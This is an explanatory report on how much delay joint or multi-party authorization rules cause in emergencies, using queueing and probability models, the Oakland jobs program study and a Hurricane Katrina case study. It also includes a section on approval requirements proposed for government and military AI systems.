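# How Much Time Joint Authorization Costs in Disasters, Cyber Incidents and Security Crises

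## What joint authorization is and what counts as its delay

Joint authorization is a rule that an action may begin only after two or more people or bodies approve it. Engineers call it multi-party authorization, and a person or body whose consent the rule requires is an approver. Companies use such rules for large payments, armies for their most destructive weapons, and governments for much routine business. The rules are meant to keep a mistaken, dishonest or compromised person from doing serious harm alone. Waiting for a second approval is mostly an irritation on an ordinary day, but it can lead to deaths or financial losses when a river is rising or an intruder is inside a computer network. Concern about such delay is old. Alexander Hamilton gave speed as one reason the United States should have a single president rather than an executive council.

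The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the smallest form of joint authorization in *SP 800-53*, its catalog of security controls for computer systems. Under "dual authorization", also known as two-person control, a sensitive command runs only after two authorized people approve it, which reduces the threat from insiders. NIST advises organizations to consider rotating the duty so that approvers have less chance to collude. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues list more benefits in *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter on how Google protects its systems. A second approver catches honest mistakes, an attacker has to compromise two people instead of one, and the approvals leave a record for later investigation. They add that the system is of little value unless approvers can really say no. For example, an engineer may not dare to reject a suspicious request from a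 manager who is standing over the desk.

An older wording of NIST's dual authorization control, which the security company Tenable reproduces in *AC 3(2)*, exempted cases where public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. In the fifth revision, NIST dropped the exemption and instead asks organizations to consider the risk of dual authorization in such cases. That risk is hard to judge without some idea of how long the second approval takes.

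### Approval, consultation, notification and the right to stop

Three weaker arrangements are easy to confuse with joint authorization. An official with a duty to consult must ask for others' views but need not follow them. An official with a duty to notify must tell others about the action but need not wait for a reply. A right to stop lets someone halt an action that has already begun.

Joint authorization differs from notification, consultation and a right to veto in what happens when the other party can't be reached. Under joint authorization, the action waits until someone reaches the missing approver. An official who only has to notify the other party leaves a message and proceeds. An official who has to consult may wait out of prudence or courtesy, so consultation can also cause delay, but the official can decide to stop waiting. If the absent person has only a right to stop the action,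 it continues.

A right to stop an action therefore does not delay its start, but it works only if the action lasts long enough for someone to interrupt it. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* raises this concern about courts. If government AI systems act faster than a judge can issue an order, people whose rights the government has violated can only seek a remedy afterwards, which is harder to get and may be worth little.

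### Approvers in sequence, approvers at once, and a quorum

Approvers can act in sequence, each receiving the request only after the previous one has finished. Governments often use a request chain, a series of offices that each check a request before sending it on. The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky studied one such system, a federal program to create jobs in Oakland, California. In their terms, as summarized in Contemporary Thinkers' *Implementation*, a program has several "decision points" and needs a "clearance" at each. They found so many obstacles, even in normal times, that they thought it incredible that federal programs are ever carried out.

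The alternative is to send the request to every approver at once. The delay is then the slowest approver's response time rather than the sum of all their response times.

A quorum relaxes the rule further by requiring approval from only *k* of *n* named approvers, such as any two of five. *How to Share a Secret* (1979), by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, gives the example of a company that signs its checks with a digital key. Giving every executive a copy of the key is "convenient but easy to misuse", while requiring all of them to cooperate on every check is "safe but inconvenient". The usual compromise is to require any three. Shamir's method divides a key into *n* pieces so that any *k* of them can rebuild it, and he recommended *n* = 2*k* − 1 as a robust choice. With three of five, for instance, the owners can still use the key if two pieces go missing, and a thief who steals two pieces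 cannot. Likewise, a rule requiring three of five approvers lets an action go ahead while two are asleep and prevents two corrupt approvers from acting by themselves. The waiting time under each arrangement can be calculated, and the differences are large.

Two other devices change the timing of approval. A standing delegation approves a defined class of actions in advance, so that a lower official may act without asking. An emergency override, which engineers call "break-glass" access, lets someone act without the usual approvals, on condition that the system logs the act and someone reviews it afterwards. Barrett and colleagues would restrict overrides to a few people, monitor every use and test the mechanism regularly. They describe teams that review recent overrides at a weekly meeting, and warn that without regular, serious review, overrides can become an everyday occurrence.

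### Authorization delay and the other reasons for a slow response

Authorization delay is the extra time before action that arises only because the rule required further approvals after the first competent official would have acted. A competent official is one with the knowledge and standing to make the decision. The delay excludes any time that would have passed without the requirement for further approvals.

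Rescuers can arrive late without having waited for a further signature, though newspapers may well describe the delay as red tape. For example, a flooded town might see no helicopter until noon because the telephone lines are down and nobody outside knows about the flood. The mayor might know but not have asked for help. The county, the state and the army might each believe that another of them is running the rescue. Or everyone might have agreed at dawn, but the nearest aircraft was four hours away.

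Of these, confusion about who is in charge is the hardest to separate from authorization delay. The number of approvers doesn't determine whether a rule is clear, since people may not know who the approver is even when only one is required. Still, each added approver is another person whose role people can misunderstand, so the two problems tend to occur together. The extra approvals caused delay only if the action would have started sooner without them, given the same emergency, information and confusion.

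That test depends on when the first official would have acted alone, so the measurement is less exact than two recorded times might suggest. Records may show when the last approver signed, but they seldom show when the first official would have acted without the others. An official who knows that three others will check the request may pass it on sooner than she would have made the decision herself.

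Whether joint authorization causes a delay also depends on what it is compared with. Barrett and colleagues describe how an engineer at Google can skip the slower routine of code review during an outage if a colleague approves. Getting that approval takes longer than acting alone but less time than the code review it replaces.

### The critical path

The critical path is the sequence of steps that determines when action can start. A delay off this path does not postpone action, because something else would have held it up anyway.

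Take an invented case. A town requests helicopters at 8:00 in the morning. The first competent officer would have agreed at 8:10, and the last required approval comes at 11:00. If the crews were ready throughout, the authorization delay is 2 hours 50 minutes. The ten minutes before 8:10 do not count, since one officer deciding alone would have needed them too. Now suppose that the crews were not ready until 10:30. Even with the officer's word at 8:10 they could not have left before 10:30, so the approvals cost only 30 minutes. Had the crews been ready at 11:30, the approvals would have cost nothing at all. In general:

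authorization delay = (the later of last approval and readiness) − (the later of first official's agreement and readiness)

The formula assumes that the crews can prepare while they wait for permission, but often they are not allowed to. If preparation takes 2 hours 20 minutes and cannot begin until authorization is complete, one officer's consent at 8:10 would have put the helicopters in the air at 10:30. The last approval, at 11:00, puts them in the air at 1:20 in the afternoon, so the delay is back to 2 hours 50 minutes. Letting the crews prepare while the approvals were pending would cut that delay by 2 hours 20 minutes without removing any approver. An account of a slow rescue should therefore include the times of preparation as well as the times of the signatures.

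### Time lost and harm done

How much harm a delay causes depends on the decision window, the time within which an action must begin if it is to prevent the harm. If the helicopters have until 3:00 in the afternoon to leave, then a delay of 2 hours 50 minutes, with departure at 11:00, causes the town some misery but no deaths. If the window closes at 10:45, the delay of only 30 minutes is fatal, because crews who could have left at 10:30 leave at 11:00. In other emergencies there is no single deadline and the harm mounts by the hour, as it does for injured people waiting for surgery. Converting lost time into lost lives or money requires knowing how the harm grows, which is usually much less certain than the times of the approvals.

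A full account would also have to include the benefits of joint authorization. Requiring approval sometimes stops an action that would have been a mistake, such as sending the only available helicopters to the wrong town. Catching those mistakes means also delaying the actions that go ahead.

### Why official inquiries give a biased sample

Much of the detailed evidence on approval times in emergencies comes from official inquiries. They have the power to collect logs and question witnesses, and they often reconstruct events minute by minute. But governments set them up after failures, so they give a skewed picture of approval systems in general.

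Inquiry reports can make long delays in joint authorization look far more common than they are. In an invented example, an agency handles 1,000 urgent requests. Joint authorization takes less than ten minutes in 980 of them and more than two hours in the other 20, and somebody dies in four of those 20. If only those four lead to inquiries, anyone who reads the reports will find a long delay in every case, although long delays occurred in 2 percent of requests and deaths in 0.4 percent. The reports also miss most refusals that prevented a disaster, because an action that never took place rarely gets an inquiry.

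Inquiries overrepresent visible failures, whether the system was too slow or too quick, so they are not always biased against approvals. After a strike on the wrong target, investigators may ask why nobody checked and may recommend another approver. Inquiries are good evidence that a certain kind of delay can happen and of how it came about, but not of how often it happens. Measuring that requires complete records of requests, including uneventful ones, and computer systems that log every approval are more likely to provide them than a chain of telephone calls.

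### Why the question arises for AI

Some researchers propose joint authorization to keep any one official from directing powerful government AI alone. Leaders have always depended on people who can refuse their orders or drag their feet. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, gives the example of South Korean commanders who refused orders during the constitutional crisis of 2024. AI systems that replace soldiers and civil servants might never refuse, and Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, expects AI to make complete presidential control of the executive branch feasible for the first time. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) suggests two arrangements for autonomous weapons. In one, senior commanders could reach large forces only through human subordinates, each in charge of a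 small group of weapons. In the other, several people would have to approve orders to a large group before they took effect, with more approvers for larger changes of objective and possibly a court veto. A separate off-switch would add a right to stop the weapons. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, would apply joint authorization to whole systems instead of single orders. Congress would have to approve an AI system before the executive used it in fields such as criminal investigation, though a statute could approve some low-risk classes in advance. A Senate bill from Kirsten Gillibrand would require only one high-ranking defense official to approve "high-consequence actions", according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout*. That is joint authorization only if somebody else must also agree.

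The main objection to joint authorization is that it takes too long. Annett, in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military*, expects faster decision-making to prove decisive in military competition. A dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic in the winter of 2025–26 illustrates the objection. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, pressed the company on whether its restrictions on autonomous weapons would hold during a missile attack. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, people familiar with the administration say that Anthropic's chief executive told the Pentagon to check with the company during such an attack. Anthropic calls that "patently false" and says that every version of its proposed contract allowed missile defense. The Philadelphia Inquirer's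 *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) reports the same conflicting accounts. The dispute concerned a supplier's terms, not approval by several officials, but the same problem applies to both, because consent that arrives too late to act on has the same effect as a refusal. An exception agreed in advance, in effect a standing delegation, would solve the problem for missile attacks. Michael replied, in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, that he had raised one scenario after another, including a hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond, and could not predict every use of AI for the next 20 years. Forethought accepts part of the objection, acknowledging that such rules may slow the adoption of AI and that protecting democracy matters only if the democracy survives foreign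 competition.

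## How the number and arrangement of approvers set the waiting time

Simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of how slow joint authorization has to be. Suppose that each approver takes 30 minutes on average to answer a request, that they respond independently, that they all say yes, and that response times follow an exponential distribution, in which short waits are common and long ones steadily rarer. If the mean is *W* minutes, the chance that an approver has not answered after *t* minutes is e^(−*t*/*W*). With a mean of 30 minutes, half of the replies arrive within 21 minutes, and about one in seven takes more than an hour.

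The exponential distribution keeps the calculations simple because the time already spent waiting does not affect the time remaining. An official who has been silent for an hour will take another 30 minutes on average, the same as one who has just received the request. This assumption is reasonable for someone who might check a phone at any moment, but poor for someone reading through a file.

### In sequence, all at once, or any few of many

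If three approvers take an average of 30 minutes each and are asked in sequence, the average wait is 90 minutes. If the requester asks all three at once and needs every answer, the average wait falls to 55 minutes. While three people might reply at any moment, the first reply comes three times as fast as it would from one person, after 10 minutes on average. The next reply takes another 15 minutes because two people remain, and the last takes another 30.

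A quorum of any two of three stops after the second reply, at 25 minutes. With any two of five, the first reply takes 30/5 = 6 minutes and the next 30/4 = 7.5, which makes 13.5. In general, the mean wait for any *k* of *n* approvers is

*W* × (1/*n* + 1/(*n* − 1) + … + 1/(*n* − *k* + 1))

Computer engineers use the same formula for jobs spread over many machines, some of which are slow. *Rateless Codes for Near-Perfect Load Balancing in Distributed Matrix-Vector Multiplication* (2018) gives the formula and the step-by-step reasoning about the gaps between replies.

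In an emergency the average may matter less than the chance of missing the decision window. The same assumptions give the chance of waiting for more than an hour:

| Arrangement | Mean wait | Chance of waiting over an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One named approver | 30 min | 14% |
| Three in sequence | 90 min | 68% |
| Three at once, all must approve | 55 min | 35% |
| Any two of three | 25 min | 5% |
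| Any three of five | 23.5 min | 2% |
| Any two of five | 13.5 min | 0.15% |

A rule that requires two approvals can be faster than a rule that requires one, if the single approval has to come from a particular person. When any of five officials can approve, the first approval would take 6 minutes and the second would add 7.5. An agency that moves from one named official to any two of five saves 24 minutes by having more people on call, but loses 7.5 of those minutes waiting for the second approval.

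Measurements on computers show the same effect, especially in the slowest cases. In *Cloudy Forecast*, Hilyard, Cui and colleagues (2023) timed messages between machines rented from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Most replies were quick, but the slowest took up to 2,900 times the average. Only one exchange in 100,000 took longer than 490.72 milliseconds when it needed a reply from one named machine, or longer than 0.85 milliseconds when it needed replies from any two of three.

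### When the assumptions fail

Officials' response times may not follow an exponential curve, for instance because a careful approver needs some minimum time to read the request. Suppose reading takes 20 minutes and the rest of the response time is exponential with a mean of 10, so the average is still 30. Approval from any two of three officials then takes 28.3 minutes on average, and approval from any two of five takes 24.5. A quorum is only a little faster than a single named official, because its members still have to read the request. When all three must approve, asking them at once saves more time than before, because they can read simultaneously and finish in 38.3 minutes on average, instead of 90 if asked one after another. Peng, Soljanin and Whiting (2020), in *Diversity/Parallelism Trade-off in Distributed Systems with Redundancy*, calculated something similar for a job spread over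 twelve computers. When the fixed part of the work was long and the random part short, the number of replies required made little difference.

Reply times can also vary more than the exponential curve allows. Peng and colleagues cite experiments on Amazon's servers in which response times fit a two-value pattern, usually fast and occasionally very slow. Officials may well behave like this too, answering promptly when at their desks and hours later when on a plane. Suppose each approver takes 10 minutes nine times in ten and 210 minutes the tenth time, which again averages 30. Three approvers who must all agree take 64 minutes on average, even when the requester asks them at once, because there is a 27 percent chance that at least one will be slow. Any two of three take under 16 minutes on average, and the benefit of a quorum grows as reply times become more erratic.

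Some approvers are also predictably faster than others. *Exploring Adaptive Byzantine Quorum Systems to Improve Latency in the WAN* (2026) compared ways of reaching agreement among machines spread over several continents, up to two of which might be faulty or malicious. When all votes counted equally and ten machines had to answer, users in Europe waited 365 milliseconds. When well-placed machines were given extra voting weight, five close together could be enough, and the wait fell to 191 milliseconds. The equivalent for officials is a duty roster of people who are awake and near a secure telephone, although those who work in the same building would also lose power at the same time.

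The most doubtful assumption is that approvers respond independently. If the same storm or meeting keeps everyone from answering, extra approvers don't help. If all five approvers reply at the same moment, getting any two approvals takes 30 minutes, as long as waiting for a single approver. Approvers may also wait for each other, as when the budget office will sign only after the lawyers have.

Five people who receive the same request may also each leave it to the others, and so respond more slowly. Under the formula, the mean wait for any two of five is 0.45 times the individual mean, so they are still faster on average than a named official with a 30-minute mean as long as their individual mean stays below 67 minutes. For any two of three, that limit is 36 minutes.

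### Approvers who cannot be reached

The analysis so far assumes that every approver eventually answers, but in practice some are out of contact throughout the emergency. A rule that requires everyone's approval then produces no decision.

Take four officials, each of whom the requester can reach with probability 0.9. The chance of reaching all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. The chance of reaching at least two is 1 minus the chance of reaching none or only one:

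1 − 0.1⁴ − 4 × 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.9963

If any two of four offices can authorize action, and each official is independently reachable with probability 0.9, the chance of reaching enough of them is 99.6 percent, compared with 90 percent for a single named official. If all four offices must agree, the chance falls to 66 percent. Giving each office a deputy who can sign and is just as reachable raises the chance of finding someone to 99 percent at each office and 96 percent at all four.

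These figures again assume that each official's availability is independent of the others'. If half of each official's 10 percent risk instead comes from a shared cause, such as a 5 percent chance that the telephone network fails for everyone, the chance of reaching at least two of the four drops to about 95 percent. Failure becomes more than ten times as likely. The chance of reaching all four rises to 77 percent, because the officials now tend to be unreachable at the same time. Much of a quorum's advantage therefore comes from having approvers who are unreachable for different reasons. Putting them in different cities, on different networks, may help more than adding a fifth approver.

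### Queues and returned requests

An approver who usually answers within minutes may take hours in a disaster, simply because everybody else is asking too. The simplest model of a queue has one approver who takes requests in order, with random arrivals and exponential handling times. The mean time from a request's arrival to its approval is then

1/(capacity − arrivals)

with both rates in requests per hour. An approver who can handle 12 requests an hour needs 5 minutes for each. At 6 arrivals an hour, the average request takes 1/6 of an hour, or 10 minutes. At 11 an hour it takes a full hour, although the approver still spends only 5 minutes on it. One further request every two hours, for a rate of 11.5, doubles the time to two hours. Three such approvers in sequence would take three hours at 11 an hour, for 15 minutes of actual work.

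When requests arrive faster than the approver can handle them, the queue grows until the surge ends. A backlog of spending requests built up at the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in 2025. If an approver who can handle 12 requests an hour receives 20 an hour for six hours, 48 are waiting at the end. Clearing them takes another eight hours, even after arrivals return to 6 an hour. The delay can therefore outlast the emergency, and it is hard to predict from how the approval rule works in quiet months.

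Handling urgent requests first shortens their wait, provided that few requests are urgent. An approver who can process 12 requests an hour, and who interrupts other work for the 2 urgent ones that arrive each hour, completes each urgent request in 1/(12 − 2) of an hour on average, or 6 minutes, however long the others wait. The benefit disappears if every office marks its own request urgent.

Queues also complicate the case for quorums. Asking five approvers about every request gets the fastest replies, but all five have to handle every request, and at 11 requests an hour they would be close to their limit. If the agency sent each request to two of the five, chosen at random, each approver would receive 4.4 an hour and take about 8 minutes to answer each one instead of 60. However, the agency would lose the protection against an approver who is asleep. A sensible compromise might be to ask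 two first and the others only if no answer comes within a few minutes.

Requests returned for correction take longer themselves and also add to the approver's load. Suppose an approver who can handle 12 requests an hour returns a quarter of them each time. Each request then needs 4/3 passes on average, so six new requests an hour become 8 arrivals an hour. Each pass takes 15 minutes instead of 10, and the total time with the approver doubles to 20 minutes, not counting the time the applicant needs to fix the form. In effect, the approver's capacity has fallen to 9 requests an hour. In a sequence of offices, the delay also depends on where a returned request has to start again. If the last of three offices sends a quarter of the requests back to the first, an average of 90 minutes becomes 120.

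### Seventy clearances in Oakland

The best-known attempt to apply such arithmetic to government is in Pressman and Wildavsky's *Implementation* (1973), a study of a federal jobs program in Oakland. In 1966 the Economic Development Administration had $23 million for public works in the city. The largest planned project was an aircraft hangar that the Port of Oakland would build and lease to World Airways, which would hire the long-term unemployed. The agency announced 3,000 jobs, but six years later there were no more than about 100.

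Pressman and Wildavsky found 30 decision points in the program's history where it needed an agreement. At each one, they counted every participant whose consent was necessary as a separate clearance, for a total of 70. For example, the plan for training workers needed the consent of the airline, two federal departments, a California agency and the Economic Development Administration. Reviews and negotiations lasted nearly two years, until the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare vetoed the plan in 1968.

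The calculation that made the book famous assumes that each of the 70 clearances independently has a 99 percent chance of success. The chance that all 70 succeed is then 0.99⁷⁰, or about 0.49, so the program is slightly more likely to fail than to succeed even when almost everyone supports it.

Pressman and Wildavsky's account of delay considers the people giving clearances as well as the number of clearances. Boulay (1981), in *Local Implementation of Public Policy*, identifies three elements in their model, which are how strongly the decision-makers care, what resources they have, and how much they dislike the program. An official who mildly favors a program but has a full desk can therefore delay it without opposing it. This is one reason to doubt that 30 minutes, or any other figure, is a fixed property of an approver, since the same person may take a month to approve a training plan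 and five minutes to approve a request during a flood.

The probability calculation has held up less well than the story. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, concluded that the supposed proof depends on its assumptions, that the probabilities have no empirical basis, and that the model fits only one special case. Raising the chance of each clearance from 99 to 99.9 percent raises the chance of overall success from 49 to 93 percent, and lowering it to 95 percent reduces the overall chance to less than 3 percent. Nobody had measured the actual chance of each clearance in Oakland. O'Toole (2011), in *The EDA in Oakland*, likewise says that Pressman and Wildavsky fitted the theory to a gripping story afterwards.

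Elinor Bowen relaxed the independence assumption in 1982. Once several agencies have signed, the next finds it harder to hold out. Officials can also bundle several clearances into one negotiation, or ask again after a refusal. If every clearance has a 99 percent chance and allows one more try, the chance that all 70 succeed rises above 99 percent. These factors make failure much less likely, but they do less to remove delay, because each further try takes time. A jobs program can survive a year of repeated requests, but a request for helicopters may have time for only one attempt. The more pessimistic calculation is then more accurate, though with far fewer than 70 clearances.

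### What the approvers catch

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz asked how the arrangement of approvers affects the mistakes an organization makes. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986) compares two extremes. In a "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if every evaluator approves it. In a "polyarchy", any one evaluator's approval is enough, so another evaluator can still approve a project that one has rejected.

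Suppose that each official approves a good request with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.2, and that officials judge independently. If two officials must both approve, 81 percent of good requests (0.9²) and 4 percent of bad ones (0.2²) pass. If either can approve alone, a request fails only when both reject it, so 99 percent of good requests and 36 percent of bad ones pass. Requiring both approvals is also slower. With the earlier response times, two officials asked at once take 45 minutes to both approve, while the first of them answers in 15 minutes.

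Sah and Stiglitz thought that the conditions under which polyarchies do better were the more plausible ones. They had economic projects in mind, and the answer depends on how common and how harmful bad requests are. If 90 of every 100 requests are good, requiring both approvals instead of either stops about 3 more bad requests and loses about 16 good ones. That is a poor bargain unless a bad action does at least five times as much harm as a good one does good. For the release of a weapon, it easily might. (These figures leave out the harm from delay itself.)

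Quorums lie between the extremes. In Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, they extended the analysis to committees that need a set level of agreement. The same two probabilities give:

| Rule | Good requests that pass | Bad requests that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 90% | 20% |
| Both of two | 81% | 4% |
| Either of two | 99% | 36% |
| Any two of three | 97% | 10% |
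| Any three of five | 99% | 6% |
| Any two of five | over 99.9% | 26% |

Requiring any two of five approvers was the fastest arrangement in the earlier table, but it is a weaker check than one official, because a bad request goes to five people and needs only two of them to approve it carelessly. Requiring any three of five, the kind of majority Shamir recommended for dividing keys, approves fewer bad requests and refuses fewer good ones than one official does. But it is not much faster than one official once some approvers say no, because each refusal means waiting for another reply. At these refusal rates, a good request takes about 29 minutes to get a decision from three of five and 30 from two of three. An agency that keeps more people on call could therefore get a considerably better check than a single named official provides, with about the same delay.

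Adding approvers cannot eliminate errors at a reasonable cost. Sah (1991) discusses an engineering theorem by Edward Moore and Claude Shannon that shows how to build a completely reliable system from unreliable parts. He points out that this requires infinitely many parts, and therefore an infinite cost.

Additional approvers improve the check only if they judge requests for themselves. An official who sees a colleague's signature and signs without reading adds nothing. If the second of two approvers always copies the first, the pair passes 90 percent of good requests and 20 percent of bad ones, the same as one official, but the request still has to wait for both. Asking all approvers at once, without showing them each other's answers, saves time and makes copying harder. However, everyone then has to read every request, including the bad ones that the first approver in a sequence would have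 rejected.

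## Requests that pass through many offices: Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana on the morning of August 29, 2005. Levees around New Orleans gave way, water covered most of the city, and thousands of people waited for days on rooftops, on highway overpasses and in the Superdome. Much of the anger afterwards was directed at the federal government, and some of it at the number of offices a request had to pass through before soldiers or helicopters could move. Two congressional inquiries examined the records. A House select committee published its report, *A Failure of Initiative*, in 2006. The Senate homeland security committee's report followed three months later and covers the armed forces in a chapter titled *Military Operations*. Both reports give clock times for individual requests, so readers can check how long the approvals took and whether anything was waiting for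 them.

### The route of a request

Each American state has its own soldiers, the National Guard, whom the governor can send out without asking anyone in Washington. Active-duty troops belong to the federal government. Under the National Response Plan, the federal rulebook of the time, a state that wanted them had to use a request chain, which *A Failure of Initiative* describes office by office:

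1. The state asks the federal coordinating officer, FEMA's senior official for the disaster.
2. That official asks the defense coordinating officer, usually a colonel whom the Pentagon has sent to the scene.
3. The colonel passes the request to the joint task force, the temporary command for federal troops in the area.
4. The task force sends it to Northern Command, the headquarters in Colorado responsible for military operations in North America.
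5. Northern Command forwards it to the office of the Secretary of Defense.
6. That office sends it to the Joint Directorate of Military Support, part of the staff of the Joint Chiefs.
7. After approval, the armed services find the units, and the help travels back down through the task force and the colonel to whoever needed it.

Every office on the way up checks that the military can meet the request and may legally do so, but most of the six only review the request and pass it on. The state and FEMA can each stop it by declining to ask, and the Secretary of Defense can refuse it. FEMA can give other federal agencies a "mission assignment", but the Pentagon treats this as a request because only the President and the Secretary of Defense can order troops to deploy.

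The Pentagon judged each request by six criteria: legality, lethality (whether troops might use deadly force or face it), risk to the troops, cost (including who pays), appropriateness (whether the mission is in the department's interest) and readiness (whether the department could still do its main job). None of the six concerns how soon the help is needed, although the Congressional Research Service's *Hurricane Katrina* (2006) notes that officials were supposed to work quickly. The Research Service says the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense applied the criteria, while the Senate committee says the Joint Directorate mainly did so and the assistant secretary's office reviewed the result for consistency with policy. The Pentagon's written directives do not settle the question, because they still named the Army as the responsible agency and did not mention Northern Command,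 which had existed for almost three years.

### Two helicopters

Ten days before the storm, the Pentagon issued a standing delegation for the hurricane season. It let the head of Northern Command send out defense coordinating officers and open military bases to FEMA without asking Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld each time. Colonel Don Harrington, a military liaison at FEMA, told Senate staff that under the old system it took a while to track down the secretary for a signature, "whether he's in China or wherever". FEMA's requests for coordinating officers and bases went through before landfall. The officers for Louisiana and Mississippi left on Saturday, a day before their formal orders.

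One early request fell outside the delegation. At 5 p.m. on Sunday, FEMA asked for transport, including two helicopters for damage survey teams. The Joint Directorate issued the order at 7 p.m. on Monday, about 12 hours after landfall. The committee puts the delay at about 24 hours, but the times it gives are 26 hours apart. An Army brigade at Fort Hood, Texas, received the order early on Tuesday, launched the helicopters within hours and had both in Baton Rouge by 1 p.m.

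The helicopters came on Tuesday, the start date FEMA's form had requested, but *Military Operations* concludes that the approval was slow. The crews left so soon after receiving the order that they had evidently been ready, and the committee thought a day was too long to approve such a request in a disaster of this size. It blamed a bureaucratic process and a habit of treating help to civilians as a secondary mission, but acknowledged that officials may not have known how bad the damage was.

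The request spent a day at the Pentagon, but the approvals delayed the surveys by much less than that. Little surveying was possible on Monday while the hurricane was passing, and FEMA had not asked for any that day. An order on Sunday evening could have put the helicopters in Baton Rouge by sunrise on Tuesday, so the approvals delayed the surveys by at most about six hours of daylight. Part of that delay came after the Joint Directorate had issued the order, while it was being passed to Texas. Although the request was for only two helicopters, the lost hours may have mattered a good deal, because FEMA needed the survey teams' findings to decide what else to request.

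Some of the difficulty came from returned requests. Captain Michael McDaniel, the Navy's liaison at FEMA, recalled the Joint Directorate telling him he couldn't ask for helicopters "that way". Scott Wells, FEMA's deputy coordinating officer in Louisiana, said the Pentagon wanted 80 to 90 percent of the information before it would commit anything.

Waiting for a formal request also delayed some preparation. At about 1 p.m. on Sunday, Lieutenant General Russel Honoré, who commanded the Army's forces east of the Mississippi, asked Northern Command for a list, by 7 p.m., of helicopters, boats and communications equipment he might need. Twelve hours after landfall, Northern Command's director of operations, Major General Richard Rowe, replied that he still could not provide the list and was "somewhat hamstrung" by the Joint Directorate's wish to wait for requests from FEMA. Other commanders prepared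 anyway. The Air Force put transport crews on alert, and a Marine general who had evacuated his New Orleans headquarters drew up lists of vehicles.

### The dispute over the 21 steps

In February 2006, the White House published its own review of the disaster. In it, the White House described a "21-step" process for obtaining military help, called the process "overly bureaucratic" and blamed it for leaving critical needs unmet. General Richard Myers, chairman of the Joint Chiefs during the storm, told Senate staff that he didn't know whether there were 21 steps, but that if there were, the process "takes 21 seconds to complete". Paul McHale, the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense, testified that "in a crisis, there are no 21 steps for approval".

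The Senate committee traced the number to a slide in a November 2005 Pentagon briefing with the words "21 steps to get a truck". The White House's count ran from the first request until the force reached the disaster site, so it included delivery as well as approval and doesn't show how many people had to agree. For the claim about unmet needs, the White House cited a written statement by Melvin Holden, the mayor-president in Baton Rouge. The committee found that the statement did not concern the Defense Department.

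The denials don't fit all the evidence either, since the helicopter request took a day. Myers and McHale were describing how the Pentagon worked after its leaders had decided to hurry, when it was often very fast. The committee also found that FEMA, which complained about slow approval, made very few requests in the first days. FEMA eventually made 93, and the committee judged that the Pentagon generally answered them quickly and well.

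That favorable record may leave out some refusals. The Pentagon maintained that it had turned down no missions, but FEMA officials told the House committee that it had effectively refused some in conversation, after which FEMA never submitted formal requests. A log of formal requests would show no delay or refusal for these missions.

### August 30: the Pentagon drops its ordinary approvals

By Tuesday morning, the Pentagon's leaders were worried about FEMA's silence. Rumsfeld was traveling with the President, so the decision fell to his acting deputy, Gordon England. England gave Admiral Timothy Keating, the head of Northern Command, what he later called a "blank check" to use any military resources Keating thought necessary. That afternoon Myers told the heads of the armed services to start moving forces on spoken orders and do the paperwork later. At 10 p.m., Northern Command widened the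 area in which local commanders could use their existing authority to save lives without prior approval.

The earlier rule may have delayed help from the Navy's helicopter carrier USS *Bataan*. Vice Admiral Mark Fitzgerald, who commanded the Second Fleet, had offered the ship on Sunday, and it followed the hurricane toward the coast with five helicopters. On Monday afternoon, a Pentagon representative at the Department of Homeland Security reported that people there were "hopping mad" about a ship with no evident legal authority to deploy. McHale's office assured them that it was only getting into position and would not join the response without a proper request. By Tuesday morning the *Bataan* was within 200 miles of New Orleans. Its orders came at 3 p.m., and its helicopters were flying by 5. If Fitzgerald would have launched them at first light, the approvals delayed them by more than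 ten hours. The ship's aircraft went on to rescue, evacuate or transport more than 2,000 people.

Coast Guard helicopters had begun rescuing people in New Orleans at about 5 p.m. on Monday, a full day earlier. According to *A Failure of Initiative*, their crews did not need orders for particular rescues in the first days, because there were people to save wherever they flew. They had no air traffic control for three days and relied on radio contact between pilots who had all had the same training. By September 20 the Coast Guard had organized the rescue or evacuation of 33,544 people. Acting without orders suited the work, since a crew can see who needs lifting from a roof and a mistaken rescue does little harm. But it also caused problems on the ground. Crews did not record where they had left people, and some of those rescued spent a long time on dry land without food, water or shelter.

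The National Guard force also grew quickly, though many governors had to agree to send troops. Early on Wednesday, Louisiana's Guard commander asked the National Guard Bureau in Washington for 5,000 more soldiers. The bureau began contacting the other states within minutes and held a video conference with all their commanders at noon. Any state that agreed could send its troops without waiting for the rest, and most settled the paperwork afterwards. More than 30,000 troops deployed in about 96 hours.

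The House report gives these totals for the disaster area, from Northern Command's timeline:

| Date | Days after landfall | National Guard | Active duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 29 | 0 | 7,522 | not given |
| August 30 | 1 | 8,573 | 1,000 |
| August 31 | 2 | 11,003 | 2,000 |
| September 1 | 3 | 13,113 | 3,000 |
| September 2 | 4 | 16,928 | 4,011 |
| September 3 | 5 | 22,624 | 4,631 |
| September 4 | 6 | 30,188 | 10,952 |
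| September 5 | 7 | 32,760 | 15,204 |
| September 6 | 8 | 42,990 | 17,417 |
| September 10 | 12 | 50,116 | 21,168 |

The figures are rough, and the National Guard Bureau's count for August 30 is about 2,000 higher. But they show that active-duty numbers stayed low for four days after the blank check, then more than doubled overnight once the President ordered ground troops to deploy on September 3.

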